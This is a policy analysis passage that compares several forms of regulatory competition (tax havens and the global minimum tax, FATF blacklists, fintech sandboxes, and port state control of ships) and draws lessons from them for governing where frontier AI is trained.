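A multinational can also benefit from another country's low tax rate without moving its business there. Its subsidiary in a low-tax country might own a patent and charge the rest of the group for using it. *The Missing Profits of Nations* (Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman, 2022) measures this profit shifting by comparing profits with wages. Local firms in tax havens typically make 30 to 40 cents of profit for every dollar they pay in wages, while foreign firms in Ireland report $8.

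Some foreign firms are more productive or use more machinery, but Tørsløv and colleagues calculate that differences in capital could explain at most a tenth of the gap. They treat most of the excess as profit shifted from elsewhere, and estimate that in 2015 multinationals moved 36% of their foreign profits, about $616 billion, to havens. American companies shifted more than half of theirs. High-tax EU countries lost about a fifth of their corporate profits, while havens collected more corporate tax as a share of national income than countries with higher rates.

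The Tax Foundation, an American think tank, criticised an earlier version of the study for confusing ordinary tax competition among developed countries with evasion through rogue ones. The distinction matters for deciding who has done wrong, but France loses the same revenue whether or not a company broke the law.

Shifting profits on paper may reduce the pressure to move factories. *The Mirage of Mobile Capital* (Cui, 2023) describes the popular argument that high taxes no longer drive investment away if a company can invest in a high-tax country and report the profit in a haven. An AI developer can't separate the location of its training from the rules that govern it in the same way. If the rules depend on where the computers are, the developer has to put the computers in a place with lighter rules to benefit from them.

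### Blacklists

The Financial Action Task Force, which sets the standards against money laundering, has assessors from other governments examine each country. A country with serious gaps usually has a year to make progress before it goes on a "grey list" and agrees to a plan with deadlines. The worst cases go on a blacklist, and the task force asks its members to scrutinise or restrict business with them. Foreign banks then ask more questions about payments from the listed country, and may charge more or close accounts.

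In June 2000 the task force named 15 uncooperative jurisdictions, including Panama, the Bahamas and the Marshall Islands, which also ran three of the big open ship registries. Panama and the Bahamas passed new laws and left the list within about a year, and by late 2006 the task force had removed every name. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that being placed on the later grey list reduces a country's capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average. This is a very large m in the exemption inequality, and banks impose most of it without a court order.

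But a country can pass the laws the assessors want and then enforce them badly. Large countries also have less to fear from being listed, because a bank can stop dealing with Panama much more easily than it can stop dealing in dollars. In 2016 the task force gave the United States its lowest rating for rules on identifying the true owners of companies, but did not put it on either list.

### A floor under tax rates

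The global minimum tax lets other governments collect tax that a haven does not. It came out of negotiations led by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, and applies to multinationals with annual revenue of at least €750 million. If one of these multinationals pays less than 15% on its profits in any country, a government can charge a top-up tax to make up the difference.

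The country where a group reports the profit can collect first, through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the parent company's country can charge the parent. If neither does, other countries where the group operates can collect the tax. A haven therefore cannot keep the profit from being taxed elsewhere by keeping its own rate low.

Suppose a German software company earns $1 billion and would pay 30% tax on it at home. It moves the profit to a subsidiary on an island that charges 2%. The table shows the result in millions of dollars. It ignores an allowance the rules give for staff and tangible assets such as buildings.

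| | Company pays | Island receives | Germany receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit stays in Germany | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Profit moves, no minimum tax | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Profit moves, Germany collects the top-up | 150 | 20 | 130 |
| Profit moves, the island collects the top-up | 150 | 150 | 0 |

Before the minimum tax, the island could save the company $130 million more in tax than a country that charged 15%. Now it can offer no extra saving, because Germany collects every dollar of tax the island waives. The island therefore does better to collect the full 15% itself. Germany still has a problem, because the company saves $150 million by moving the profit, down from $280 million before the minimum tax.

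Havens have responded much as the example predicts. *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda expect large windfalls from the tax, despite earlier fears that companies would leave. Ireland expects €5 billion from its 15% rate in 2027 and about €3 billion a year in the longer term (The Irish Times, *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year*, 2026).

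Speck also asks whether countries will now compete through tax incentives instead, which the rules partly allow. Under the OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2026), certain incentives tied to spending or production no longer trigger a top-up, within a cap. The cap is normally 5.5% of a group's payroll costs in the country or of the yearly depreciation of its tangible assets there, whichever is greater. A data centre whose chips and buildings lose $1 billion in value each year could therefore receive up to $55 million a year in such incentives. Countries can still use tax incentives to compete for a large group's data centres, even though they can no longer gain much by attracting its paper profits with a 2% rate.

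### The American exemption

The United States accepted a minimum tax in 2021 but later turned against it. When President Trump took office in January 2025, he declared in an executive order that the deal had "no force or effect" in the United States, according to Albany Advertiser's *Global minimum tax deal update backed by 145 countries* (2026). That June, the G7 countries agreed to exclude groups with American parents from two of the three ways of collecting the top-up tax, arguing that US law already taxed their profits sufficiently. The wider OECD-led group put this into effect through a package agreed in January 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two Side by Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026).

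Under the package, other governments can't charge a top-up on an American group's profits in a third country. If the German software company had an American parent, only the island could collect the missing $130 million under the minimum tax rules. The United States would still apply its own tax on foreign income.

In principle, any country can qualify for this treatment if it has a statutory corporate rate of at least 20%, a minimum tax of its own and a broad tax on its companies' foreign profits, with no material risk that those companies will pay less than 15% overall. But the test for foreign profits combines them, whereas the global minimum applies country by country. A group that paid 30% on $100 million in one country and nothing on $100 million in a haven would average 15%, but under the ordinary rules it would owe $15 million on the haven profit. DLA Piper noted that the United States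 was the only country that qualified in January 2026.

Fear of American retaliation was part of the background to the global tax deal. Bloomberg Government's *New Global Tax Deal Delivers Clarity, OECD’s Business Group Says* (2026) quotes the OECD's business advisory body welcoming a deal that "averts potential retaliatory tax measures". Critics cited by RegFollower, a tax news service, say the deal lets off powerful multinationals and gives up billions in revenue.

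The agreement survived, though. More than 65 countries had begun to implement the minimum tax by January 2026, according to CommBank's *OECD's global minimum tax deal update backed by 145 countries* (2026), and American groups must still pay a domestic top-up tax in any country that has one. The OECD will review the arrangement by 2029 and will look, among other things, for companies that have restructured to pay less tax. A German group that came under an American parent would be one example.

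The United States won this exemption for its companies wherever they operate, which a small tax haven could never have done. The part of the tax that survived intact applies to profits within a country's own borders, and that country can apply it without cooperation from the parent company's home government.

### Booking a profit and moving a cluster

Rules on AI training are harder to escape than taxes on profit, so the scale of profit shifting is a poor guide to how much training will move. A company can shift $1 billion in profit with a licensing agreement between two subsidiaries. A new training cluster takes about two years to build and needs power, chips and, in many countries, an American export licence. But a government that loses a cluster also loses construction and jobs, so a credible threat to move one might be more persuasive than a threat to shift profit.

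A developer can move other parts of its business on paper by changing which subsidiary owns the model's weights, signs contracts with customers or would have to pay after an accident. If a law's duties depend on one of these, companies can avoid them in the same ways they avoid taxes. California's SB 53 guards against one such move by counting affiliates' revenue towards its $500 million threshold, so a company can't escape the duties placed on larger developers by spreading its sales among subsidiaries.

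BCCI's loans also suggest that a regulator could miss a problem if it lacks information from the whole corporate group. Suppose Larkspur trains a model through one subsidiary in the desert country, adapts it through a second in Singapore and sells it through a third in Ireland. Irish officials could test the finished model without learning that someone had broken into the desert data centre and copied an early version. Officials in Singapore might know only about the adaptation.

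For most leading developers, the natural supervisor of the whole group would be the United States. Unlike Luxembourg, which lacked the means to supervise BCCI, the US government has the means to supervise developers, but no federal statute requires it to. Importing countries could respond as the Basel standards suggest, by refusing developers whose home supervisor isn't good enough. The proposal to certify jurisdictions for AI would have them do much the same. But they would lose far more by refusing US developers than by refusing a bank from Luxembourg.

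The top-up tax would be harder to copy, because governments collect it partly for the revenue, whereas safety testing costs money. An importing country could still remove some of a host's advantage by charging the developer for any tests the host had waived. If the host's exemption saved Larkspur $40 million in testing and France charged it $40 million to run the same tests, Larkspur would gain nothing. But France could do this only for tests that work on a finished model, not for security during training.

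The United States might also ask for an exemption from foreign AI rules like the one it obtained from the minimum tax. Other governments could set the same condition, that American law must achieve a similar result, which the United States would currently struggle to meet. Governments worried about losing access to American models might grant the exemption anyway. If they did, they would do better to keep the rules that apply to sales in their own markets, which they can enforce without American help.

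## What fintech sandboxes achieved

Financial regulators who set up sandboxes relax rules to attract business, as tax havens do, but they also hope to learn whether the rules were any good. They have run these programmes for about a decade, mostly for fintechs, companies that use new technology to provide financial services. Their record gives some idea of the size of two quantities in the exemption inequality: l, the value of what a host learns from an exemption, and h, the harm the exemption does at home.

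### From application to exit

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) announced the first fintech sandbox in 2015 and opened it to applications in 2016. According to *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020), the FCA admitted firms in groups twice a year. An applicant had to offer a genuine innovation that would benefit British consumers and show that it needed the regulator's help. It also needed a plan for the test and a way to protect customers and compensate them if something went wrong.

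The FCA gave each successful applicant a case officer, who helped it design the test and complete the paperwork for authorisation. The firm then sold its product to a limited number of customers and reported regularly to the FCA. After six months it submitted a final report and left the sandbox, often to apply for permanent authorisation. By April 2019 the FCA had accepted 118 firms in five groups. Each firm got some relief from the usual licensing process and a lot of free advice, so it is hard to tell which helped.

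Other governments soon copied the idea. *Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Sandboxes* (Nabil, 2024) cites a World Bank study that counted 73 sandboxes, some only announced, in 57 jurisdictions by November 2020. Not every sandbox relaxed rules. *A Better Model for Australia's Enhanced FinTech Sandbox* (Didenko, 2021) points out that the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau decided against exemptions in its 2019 sandbox and offered companies only a binding assurance that particular features of a product complied with the law.

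### What happened to the firms

Cornelli and colleagues found that firms raised about 15% more capital after entering the FCA's sandbox, or roughly $700,000, and that their probability of raising any rose by 50%. They compared these firms with firms that would enter later, which the FCA also judged good enough to admit, and separately with firms that never entered, matched by age, industry, location and the chief executive's gender. Both comparisons gave nearly the same result. The published version of the study, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), also finds that entry improved firms' survival rates and increased their patenting.

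The gain in funding came mostly in the first two quarters after entry, and small, young firms benefited most. Firms also attracted more first-time and foreign investors. Firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law benefited less. Cornelli and colleagues conclude that acceptance by the FCA reassured investors who knew little about a firm, and that case officers saved firms some of the cost of understanding the rules. If so, a regulator might achieve much the same effect by vetting and advising firms without relaxing any rules.

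*The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) studied the same programme and found less benefit to participants. It matched each sandbox firm with a fast-growing company founded in the same industry and year. The sandbox firms had an average of 22 employees, compared with 11 at the matched companies, and were more likely to raise money. But they did not do significantly better after entering the sandbox than before. They raised money in 19.6% of quarters before entry and 16.2% afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

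This suggests the FCA was better at picking promising firms than at improving them. But the fundraising comparison included only 38 sandbox firms, so it could have missed a moderate benefit. Hellmann and colleagues think the two studies may disagree partly because their statistical models treat firms' characteristics differently.

Even the larger estimate implies that s, the investment that an exemption attracts, is modest. If all 118 firms had raised an extra $700,000, the total would be about $83 million, less than a tenth of the smallest project that Argentina's Súper RIGI bill would accept. Some of that money might have gone to other British firms anyway. A country can also attract fintech investment without a sandbox. Cornelli and colleagues report that American start-ups raised 47% of the world's fintech funding over the previous decade and British ones 18%, although American regulators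 used sandboxes much less.

These findings don't show whether customers were better off. A firm that sold bad loans through a well-designed app could also raise more money after entering a sandbox. According to the published study, its results "do not necessarily imply that sandboxes are unambiguously welfare-enhancing", because sandboxes often cost public money and governments also care about consumers and financial stability. Neither study measured customers' losses, so neither provides an estimate of h.

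### What regulators learned

There is some evidence that sandboxes produce useful knowledge. Hellmann and colleagues found that when a firm entered the FCA's sandbox, more start-ups appeared in its industry two or three quarters later, and more companies in that industry raised money after a year. They suggest that companies copy solutions the regulator has already accepted. For example, the first regulated equity crowdfunding platform in Britain, which let people buy small stakes in companies online, agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves through short tutorials and quizzes. Later platforms knew that the FCA would probably accept the same method. The finding is tentative because the link was significant for only some of the time gaps tested.

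Sandboxes can also lead to new rules. *Early Lessons on Regulatory Innovations to Enable Inclusive FinTech* (2019), a joint report by the United Nations' UNSGSA FinTech Working Group and the Cambridge research centre CCAF, cites Malaysia, where the central bank's sandbox led to a modified licensing regime.

But the report, which draws on interviews with more than 40 regulators and other experts, is fairly sceptical overall. It concludes that regulators could settle most of the questions raised in sandbox tests without a live test. Innovation offices, where staff explain the rules to companies and hear about their products, could often achieve similar results more cheaply. An office can start with two or three people, whereas a sandbox needs significantly more for the design stage alone. Almost two-thirds of the regulators interviewed said they had significantly underestimated the resources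 their sandboxes would need.

Innovation offices also reached many more companies than sandboxes did. The Dutch office had advised around 600 firms, and Singapore's had dealt with more than 500. The report estimates that all the world's sandboxes had supported around 100. That estimate looks too low, since the FCA alone had accepted 118 firms by April 2019. But even a figure several times higher would not change the comparison much.

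This matters for the exemption inequality because l should include only what a host would not have learned without granting the exemption. Suppose a regulator would learn something worth $5 million from a sandbox test, but could learn $4 million worth of it by questioning the company and examining its product under the normal rules. The exemption then adds only $1 million worth of learning. If it also exposes customers to $2 million in expected losses, that learning doesn't justify the exemption.

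### Canada's crypto platforms

*Sandbox Fictions* (Sarro, 2025) examines what happened when Canadian securities regulators used sandboxes to oversee cryptoasset trading platforms. The law broadly prohibited what these platforms were doing, so they had a reason to approach the regulators and accept conditions in return for relief.

Those conditions reduced the biggest danger to customers, that a platform's managers would steal their assets or fail to protect them. The collapses of QuadrigaCX, a Canadian platform, in 2019 and FTX in 2022 had shown how serious this could be. The regulators did worse with unfamiliar risks. According to Sarro, they tended to act only when a risk resembled one they knew from ordinary securities, or when it had already hurt enough people to draw attention to their inaction. A sandbox is supposed to help regulators spot new dangers before so many people are hurt.

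The relief also lasted much longer than a trial. When Sarro wrote, 19 platforms still had individual waivers, long after nominally leaving the sandbox. The terms sometimes varied between platforms without public explanation. In 2023 and 2024 the regulators tolerated trading in stablecoins (cryptoassets designed to hold a steady value), although their public statements suggested that this broke the terms.

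Firms in the FCA's sandbox normally finished after six months. Public Citizen's *Regulatory Sandboxes in Financial Services* (2026), a fact sheet from an American campaign group, is therefore too sweeping when it says there is evidence that a firm accepted into a sandbox "never escapes", though this describes the Canadian platforms fairly well.

It is less clear that Canada ended up with weaker protection than it would otherwise have had. The regulators could have shut the platforms down, which might have protected customers better or sent them to platforms abroad. They had leverage over the platforms because they could waive a prohibition in exchange for conditions. A government that promises not to regulate AI gives up that leverage, because developers that need no waiver have no reason to accept conditions.

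### Testing in several countries at once

Many fintechs want to sell in more than one country, so a group of regulators called the Global Financial Innovation Network (GFIN) tried to create a "global sandbox". It ran a pilot in 2019 and then a full trial, which opened for applications in October 2020. GFIN reported the results in *Cross-Border Testing* (2020) and *The Global Financial Innovation Network Cross-Border Testing Initiative* (2022).

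| | Pilot | Full trial |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators taking part | 17 | 23 |
| Applications | 44 | 38 |
| Firms that went on to plan a test | 8 | 9 |
| Firms that ran a live test | 0 | 2 |

The regulators had not agreed on common rules, so a firm had to meet the criteria of each regulator it applied to, and some firms applied to more than a dozen. Other firms had products that weren't ready, or had not found the authorised local partner that some countries required.

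Both firms that reached live testing were developing tools that regulators could use. Bedrock AI's software looked for signs of trouble in Canadian companies' disclosures, and Business Reporting – Advisory Group was working on a template for reporting sustainability risks. Neither test provides much evidence about how to protect ordinary customers from a risky financial product sold across borders.

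A joint test that has to satisfy every country's criteria gives firms little opportunity for regulatory arbitrage. But if hardly any firms can pass, regulators also learn little from it.

### Allen's critique and the case for the defence

Hilary Allen, an American law professor, has written some of the most detailed criticism of sandboxes. In *Sandbox Boundaries* (2019), she conceded that sacrificing some protections might be justifiable if regulators learned enough in return. By 2025, in *Regulatory Sandboxes*, she doubted that regulators were learning enough.

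Her first objection is that sandbox firms are unrepresentative. A company that has designed its product to comply with the law doesn't need to apply, and one that thinks the law doesn't cover it won't apply either. Regulators then choose among the rest, often without clear criteria. They may learn a lot about the firms they admit but still have a misleading picture of the industry.

Allen also worries about regulatory capture. Officials who get most of their information from a company may gradually adopt its views, especially if they don't understand the technology well enough to challenge them. A sandbox makes this more likely because the regulator has chosen the firm and wants it to succeed. Allen calls such a regulator a "cheerleader". It may also be reluctant to share what it learns with other regulators, particularly those supervising rival firms. If she is right, a sandbox can both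 reduce l and increase h.

Her case against AI sandboxes relies partly on doubts about whether generative AI is useful, with examples such as a model that miscounted the letters in "strawberry". Those doubts are less convincing now, but companies with a very useful technology could capture regulators just as easily, and perhaps more easily.

Nabil defends sandboxes, arguing that close supervision lets regulators see how rules affect real companies and customers, and use that evidence to improve the rules for everyone. He blames disappointing results largely on poor design. Several American states, for example, created fintech sandboxes that struggled to attract firms and had little effect on wider regulation. He thinks a few well-designed national programmes would be better.

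Nabil's best American example is in legal services. In 2020 Utah's Supreme Court created a sandbox that let businesses owned by non-lawyers, and some other providers, offer services such as filling in marriage and immigration forms. It has admitted more than 30 providers. Relaxing the old rules had an obvious potential benefit because they had kept these competitors out. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, have entered the market without needing anything like a lawyer's licence.

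Knight and Mitchell favour experimenting but warn in *The Sandbox Paradox* that a sandbox may be unfair to competitors outside it. A regulator could avoid this by relaxing a rule for every small firm that meets set conditions, as Allen suggests, but it would then have to supervise many more firms or watch each one less closely.

Allen and Nabil both want regulators to learn from new technology, but Nabil thinks relaxing rules is a good way to do it and Allen does not. So far the evidence supports Allen. The benefits that researchers have measured could come largely from how firms were selected and the advice they received, and nobody has shown that regulators learned enough from relaxed rules to make up for the lost protection. But the harm is just as poorly measured, so it is too early to conclude that fintech sandboxes have done more harm than good.

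### Whether countries competed on lax terms

There seems to be little direct evidence that fintechs chose sandboxes for their lax rules, or that governments loosened their sandboxes' terms in response to one another. The rapid spread of sandboxes shows that governments copied each other, but not that they cut standards to keep up.

Australia comes closest to a race to the bottom. Its first sandbox, which opened in December 2016, let eligible firms test certain products without a licence or individual approval from the regulator. It attracted only seven firms in almost four years. In September 2020 the government replaced it with an "enhanced" version that widened the exemption. The minister who introduced the legislation called the new version the world's "most forward-leaning" fintech sandbox. One senator objected that the country was deregulating just after a public inquiry had exposed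 serious misconduct by its banks.

The minister was clearly thinking about Australia's international reputation. But Didenko explains the reform mainly as an attempt to fix a programme that few firms had used, so the reform is weak evidence that Australia was responding to looser terms abroad. Didenko thinks the government should have switched to a sandbox in which the regulator approves each firm.

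The low turnout for Australia's exemption also suggests that firms don't simply go where scrutiny is lightest. The FCA examined every applicant, yet it admitted 118 firms in about two and a half years. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scrutiny, because Britain has a much larger fintech industry and Australia's exemption had its own restrictions. But it is consistent with the finding that firms value a regulator's approval and advice.

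A government may also regulate firms leniently to protect its image. Allen cites Sarro's suggestion that Canadian regulators could have stopped the crypto platforms from operating, but might have looked hostile to innovation if they had. She also cites research on the "signaling effect" of a sandbox, through which a country shows companies that it welcomes their business. The signal is worth less as more countries send it, much like the advantage from an exemption in the two-country game. But a government can send this signal without lowering any standard, by setting up a helpful innovation office.

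Fintechs also had less opportunity for regulatory arbitrage than shipowners do. Permission to test a payment app in Britain doesn't allow a firm to sell it in Singapore. In GFIN's pilot, the average firm submitted between four and six applications, which suggests that many wanted access to more markets. By contrast, if a government relaxes its rules for an AI training cluster, the model trained there may serve customers all over the world.

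### What carries over to frontier AI

The finding that regulators can often learn without a live test probably applies to frontier AI too. Officials can test a model's abilities before release without exempting the developer from a safety rule. They would learn more from a live trial about how people use the model after release, but they could also study that under the normal rules.

The fundraising results are the best evidence for sandboxes, but they carry over less well to frontier AI. FCA approval helped small, young firms that investors knew little about. Larkspur, the hypothetical frontier developer, already has investors, lawyers and a well-known name. It would gain little from official approval and would probably join a sandbox mainly for the relief from rules.

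Large participants would also make regulatory capture more likely. The FCA admitted about 25 firms at a time and could let one fail without much embarrassment. If a host's sandbox had only two developers and one had promised to build a $10 billion data centre, officials would find it much harder to end that developer's test. The Canadian experience suggests that they might keep renewing the developer's waiver, particularly once businesses depended on its model.

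Researchers would also struggle to tell whether a sandbox for frontier AI had worked. Cornelli and colleagues could compare dozens of fintech firms that entered at different times, but nobody could do that with two or three frontier developers whose models, budgets and safety practices all differ.

The biggest difference between fintech and frontier AI tests is how well a regulator can contain them. If 500 people try a new payment app and each can keep at most £1,000 in it, the most they can lose from their accounts is £500,000. The regulator can require the firm to set that much aside before the test begins. Capping the number of users would not limit the harm from a frontier model in the same way.

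Most customers in the FCA's sandbox were in Britain, where they could complain to the regulator and to their members of Parliament. A country that exempted a frontier developer might be home to few of the developer's users, so its officials would face fewer complaints if a test went badly.

A large AI developer might overcome GFIN's difficulties more easily, since it could afford lawyers in a dozen countries and would have little trouble finding local partners. But the regulators would still have to agree on what counts as a safe test, and each would need to trust the others to report bad results about a company they wanted to attract.

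## How port state control works and how well

Port state control is the inspection of foreign ships by the countries whose ports they visit. The ships' owners would mostly rather be left alone, and their flag states may have attracted them by promising to do so. A financial regulator that runs a sandbox, by contrast, chooses among firms that have asked to join.

### From the Amoco Cadiz to the Paris Memorandum

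In early March 1978 a group of European maritime authorities agreed in The Hague to check standards on foreign merchant ships, mainly crews' living and working conditions. Two weeks later the Liberian-flagged tanker *Amoco Cadiz* ran aground off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tons of oil. The public wanted much stricter safety rules, and the International Association of Ports and Harbors' *Paris Memorandum of Understanding* credits such pressure with producing a broader agreement that covered safety at sea and pollution as well as crews.

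Fourteen European countries signed that agreement, the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, in January 1982. The group it created, usually known as the Paris MoU, now has 27 active members, including Canada. It suspended Russia in May 2022.

The memorandum's members enforce existing international conventions on matters such as lifeboats, oil discharges, crew training and seafarers' contracts. The memorandum itself sets no safety standards. The ports act when a flag state has failed to enforce the conventions.

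Ports compete for ships, much as registries do. If Rotterdam detained dangerous ships and Antwerp didn't, some owners would unload in Antwerp, and Rotterdam would have a reason to relax its own enforcement. The preamble to the *1982 Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control*, as reproduced by the Centre for International Law (2019), recognises "the need to avoid distorting competition between ports".

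They agreed to share the inspections. The group estimates how many the region needs in a year and gives each member a quota based on how many ships call there. If the region needs 16,000 inspections, a country that receives a tenth of the ship calls has to carry out about 1,600. The memorandum is voluntary, but the European Union has turned its main commitments into binding law for EU members.

Eight similar agreements now cover the Asia-Pacific region, Latin America, the Caribbean, the Mediterranean, the Black Sea, the Indian Ocean, the Gulf, and West and Central Africa. The US Coast Guard runs its own programme.

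### No more favourable treatment

Under the rule of no more favourable treatment, a port state that has joined a convention applies the convention's standards to every foreign ship, including ships whose flag state has not joined. This prevents flag states from protecting their shipowners by refusing to join.

Suppose a registry advertises that it has never joined the convention on preventing pollution from ships, and one of its tankers arrives in Le Havre without the certificates the convention requires. Because the French inspectors can't rely on those certificates, they must examine the tanker more closely than they would a ship from a member country. They may consider other documents, but if the tanker falls short, they must restrict it until it offers a comparable level of safety and environmental protection.

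*What is the “no more favourable treatment” clause* (Lo Piccolo, 2022), a note for shipowners from the Bahamas' maritime authority, explains that the rule is meant to ensure that ships whose countries have ratified a convention are not at a competitive disadvantage. That gives countries with strict rules a commercial reason to support it. The Indian Ocean MOU contains the same rule. The rule works only where the port's country has joined the convention, so ships can still easily avoid a standard that few port states have accepted.

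### An inspection from start to finish

The *Petrel* is a hypothetical 20-year-old bulk carrier that flies the flag of Comoros and is bringing grain to Rotterdam. Before it arrives, it already has a risk profile in THETIS, a shared database that recalculates the profile every day. The table shows how a ship collects points under the 2019 text.

| Feature of the ship | Points |
|---|---|
| Oil or chemical tanker, gas carrier, bulk carrier or passenger ship | 2 |
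| More than 12 years old | 1 |
| Flag on the black list | 1 or 2, depending on how bad its record is |
| Certificates from an organisation with a poor record | 1 |
| Operating company with a poor record | 2 |
| Two or more detentions in the past 36 months | 1 |

A ship with five points or more is high risk. The *Petrel* gets two for being a bulk carrier, one for its age and two for its flag, so it is high risk even if its operator has an average record. A low-risk ship needs a white-listed flag whose government the International Maritime Organization has audited. It also needs a well-performing operator and certifying organisation, no detentions in the past three years, and no more than five faults at any inspection in that time.

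A ship's risk profile determines when its next inspection is due. Inspectors may board a high-risk ship five months after its last inspection in the region, and must do so after six. These periods are 10 and 12 months for a standard-risk ship, and 24 and 36 months for a low-risk one. Regardless of the timetable, inspectors must inspect a ship that has been in a collision on its way to port, and may inspect one after a complaint from a sailor or a warning from a harbour pilot.

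On an ordinary ship, the inspector starts by checking the certificates and walking through the bridge, the living quarters, the galley, the decks and the engine room. The list of documents to examine has 86 items, though no ship needs all of them. The inspector carries out a more detailed inspection if there are clear grounds for suspicion, such as false records, missing equipment or key crew members who can't communicate with one another.

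The *Petrel* gets an expanded inspection straight away because it is high risk. The inspection covers 14 areas, from the hull and fire safety to working conditions, and the ship must stay in port until the inspectors finish.

Inspectors record each breach as a deficiency. Paris MoU's *Port State Control* (2026), the group's latest annual report, records deficiencies in 9,879 of the 16,474 inspections in 2025, or 60%. Fire safety accounted for the largest share of deficiencies, about 17%. The ship's master usually just has to correct the deficiencies, sometimes at a later port.

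Inspectors detain a ship when its deficiencies are clearly hazardous to safety, health or the environment. If the *Petrel*'s fire pumps don't work, it may not sail until they do, unless the inspectors let it go directly to a repair yard. The Dutch authority notifies the flag state and the organisation that certified the ship. The owner can appeal, but the ship remains detained in the meantime. The owner must also pay for the inspection before the authority releases the ship.

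Ships that are detained repeatedly lose access to the region's ports. Under the 2019 text, a ship with a grey-listed flag is banned after a third detention within 24 months, and one with a black-listed flag after a third within 36 months. The first ban lasts at least three months and the second at least twelve. A further detention brings a third ban, which lasts at least two years and becomes permanent if the ship does not have a white-listed flag and a well-performing operator by then. A ship can also be banned if it sails without meeting the inspectors' conditions or does not arrive at the repair yard.

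A ban continues on the same terms if the ship changes its flag or owner, according to Britain's notice to shipowners, *MSN 1832 (M) Amendment 2 The Merchant Shipping (Port State Control) Regulations* (2025). The group issued 19 bans in 2025, up from 15 the year before.

### The white, grey and black lists

The Paris MoU assigns flags to its lists by testing whether each flag's three-year detention record differs from a fixed yardstick by more than chance would explain. Ranking flags by detention rate alone would be unfair to small registries, because one bad ship out of 30 could ruin a good record.

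Let N be the number of inspections of a flag's ships over the three years and p the yardstick, which the group has set at 7%. The two limits are

**Np ± (0.5 + 1.645 × √(Np(1 − p)))**

Np is the number of detentions a flag would have if its rate were exactly 7%. The square root measures how much that number would typically vary by chance. Multiplying it by 1.645 sets the confidence level at 95%, and the 0.5 corrects for detentions coming in whole numbers.

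For a flag with 100 inspections, Np is 7 and the square root of 6.51 is about 2.55. The margin is 0.5 + 1.645 × 2.55, or about 4.7, so the limits are 11.7 and 2.3. The flag goes on the black list if it has twelve or more detentions, the white list if it has two or fewer, and the grey list if it has any number in between.

The formula reproduces the limits in the latest report, which covers 2023 to 2025. The group published 40 white flags, 19 grey and 10 black. These are some of them:

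| Flag | Inspections | Detentions | Rate | White up to | Black above | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% | 104 | 140 | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | 408 | 476 | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | 369 | 433 | White |
| Sierra Leone | 172 | 10 | 5.8% | 6 | 18 | Grey |
| Palau | 517 | 60 | 11.6% | – | 46 | Black |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | – | 25 | Black |
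| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | – | 15 | Black |

Panama is on the white list and Sierra Leone on the grey list, although inspectors detained their ships at almost the same rate. A flag with a true detention rate of 7% could easily have an observed rate of 5.9% over Sierra Leone's 172 inspections, but this is very unlikely over Panama's 5,731.

The test for flags is also lenient. Inspectors detained ships in only 4.18% of inspections in 2025, so a large registry can be clearly worse than average and still be rated white, as Panama is. The group plans to change the test in July 2027. Paris MoU's *Information on new RO performance calculation* describes the new test for the private organisations that certify ships, which the group designed to be consistent with the new one for flags. A record better than the overall average will count as high performance, and a detention rate at least twice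 the average will count as low. If the new flag test uses the same thresholds, Panama and Liberia would both drop to the middle category on their current records.

### What a bad listing costs an owner

If the *Petrel* moved to a white-listed flag, it would lose two of its five points and become a standard-risk ship. Inspectors would board it about three times in three years instead of six. The owner could therefore halve inspections without repairing anything, so owners have a reason to leave black-listed registries.

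How much this matters depends on the ship's condition. *The Inspection Iceberg*, by RightShip, a company that sells maritime risk information, estimates that ships lost an average of 5.6 days per detention in 2025. A ship earning $20,000 a day, a figure chosen for illustration, would lose $112,000 in earnings, before any repair costs.

If the *Petrel* is sound and has a 2% chance of detention at each inspection, three extra inspections add about $7,000 to its expected losses over three years. If it is in poor condition and the chance is 30%, they add about $100,000. At 30%, the chance of at least three detentions, which is enough for a ban if the ship flies a black-listed flag, rises from about 3% with three inspections to 26% with six, assuming the inspections are independent. A three-month ban could cost another $1.8 million if the ship found no work elsewhere.

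Frequent inspections seriously threaten careless shipowners but are only a minor nuisance to careful ones. Being put on the black list can also make a registry worse, because careful owners may leave to avoid the inspections and the bad name, and it is left with owners whom better flags won't accept.

Detention also does some damage to an owner's reputation. The group publishes each detained ship's name, its operator and the reasons for detention. For ships carrying bulk cargo, it also names the company that chartered the ship. A grain trader that doesn't want to be named has a reason to ask about a ship's record before hiring it.

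Registries respond too, as Panama did when it gave up tonnage to get back on the white list.

### Whether inspections make ships safer

The most direct evidence comes from Sweden. *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections* (Cariou, Mejia and Wolff, 2008) used 4,080 records from the Swedish Maritime Administration for 1996 to 2001. For 874 repeat inspections, it compared the ship's deficiencies with those found at the previous inspection, and the number had fallen by 63%.

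That is a large drop, but some of it would probably have happened anyway. A ship that does unusually badly at one inspection will tend to do better at the next by chance alone. Owners of the worst ships may have scrapped them or sent them elsewhere, so inspectors never saw them again. A crew that knows what inspectors look for may repair those things first. The 63% is best read as an upper estimate of how much inspections improved the ships that came back.

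The Swedish records also support the way the Paris MoU chooses ships to inspect. Cariou and colleagues found that a ship's age, type and flag all helped predict its deficiencies, and the MoU's risk profile gives points for each.

Fewer deficiencies matter only if they lead to fewer accidents. In *Econometric analysis on the effectiveness across port state control regimes*, Knapp and Franses (2007) combined 183,819 inspections from several regimes with casualty records from three sources over six years to estimate how inspections changed a ship's probability of having an accident. They could measure an effect on very serious casualties, such as the loss of a ship, but not on serious or less serious ones.

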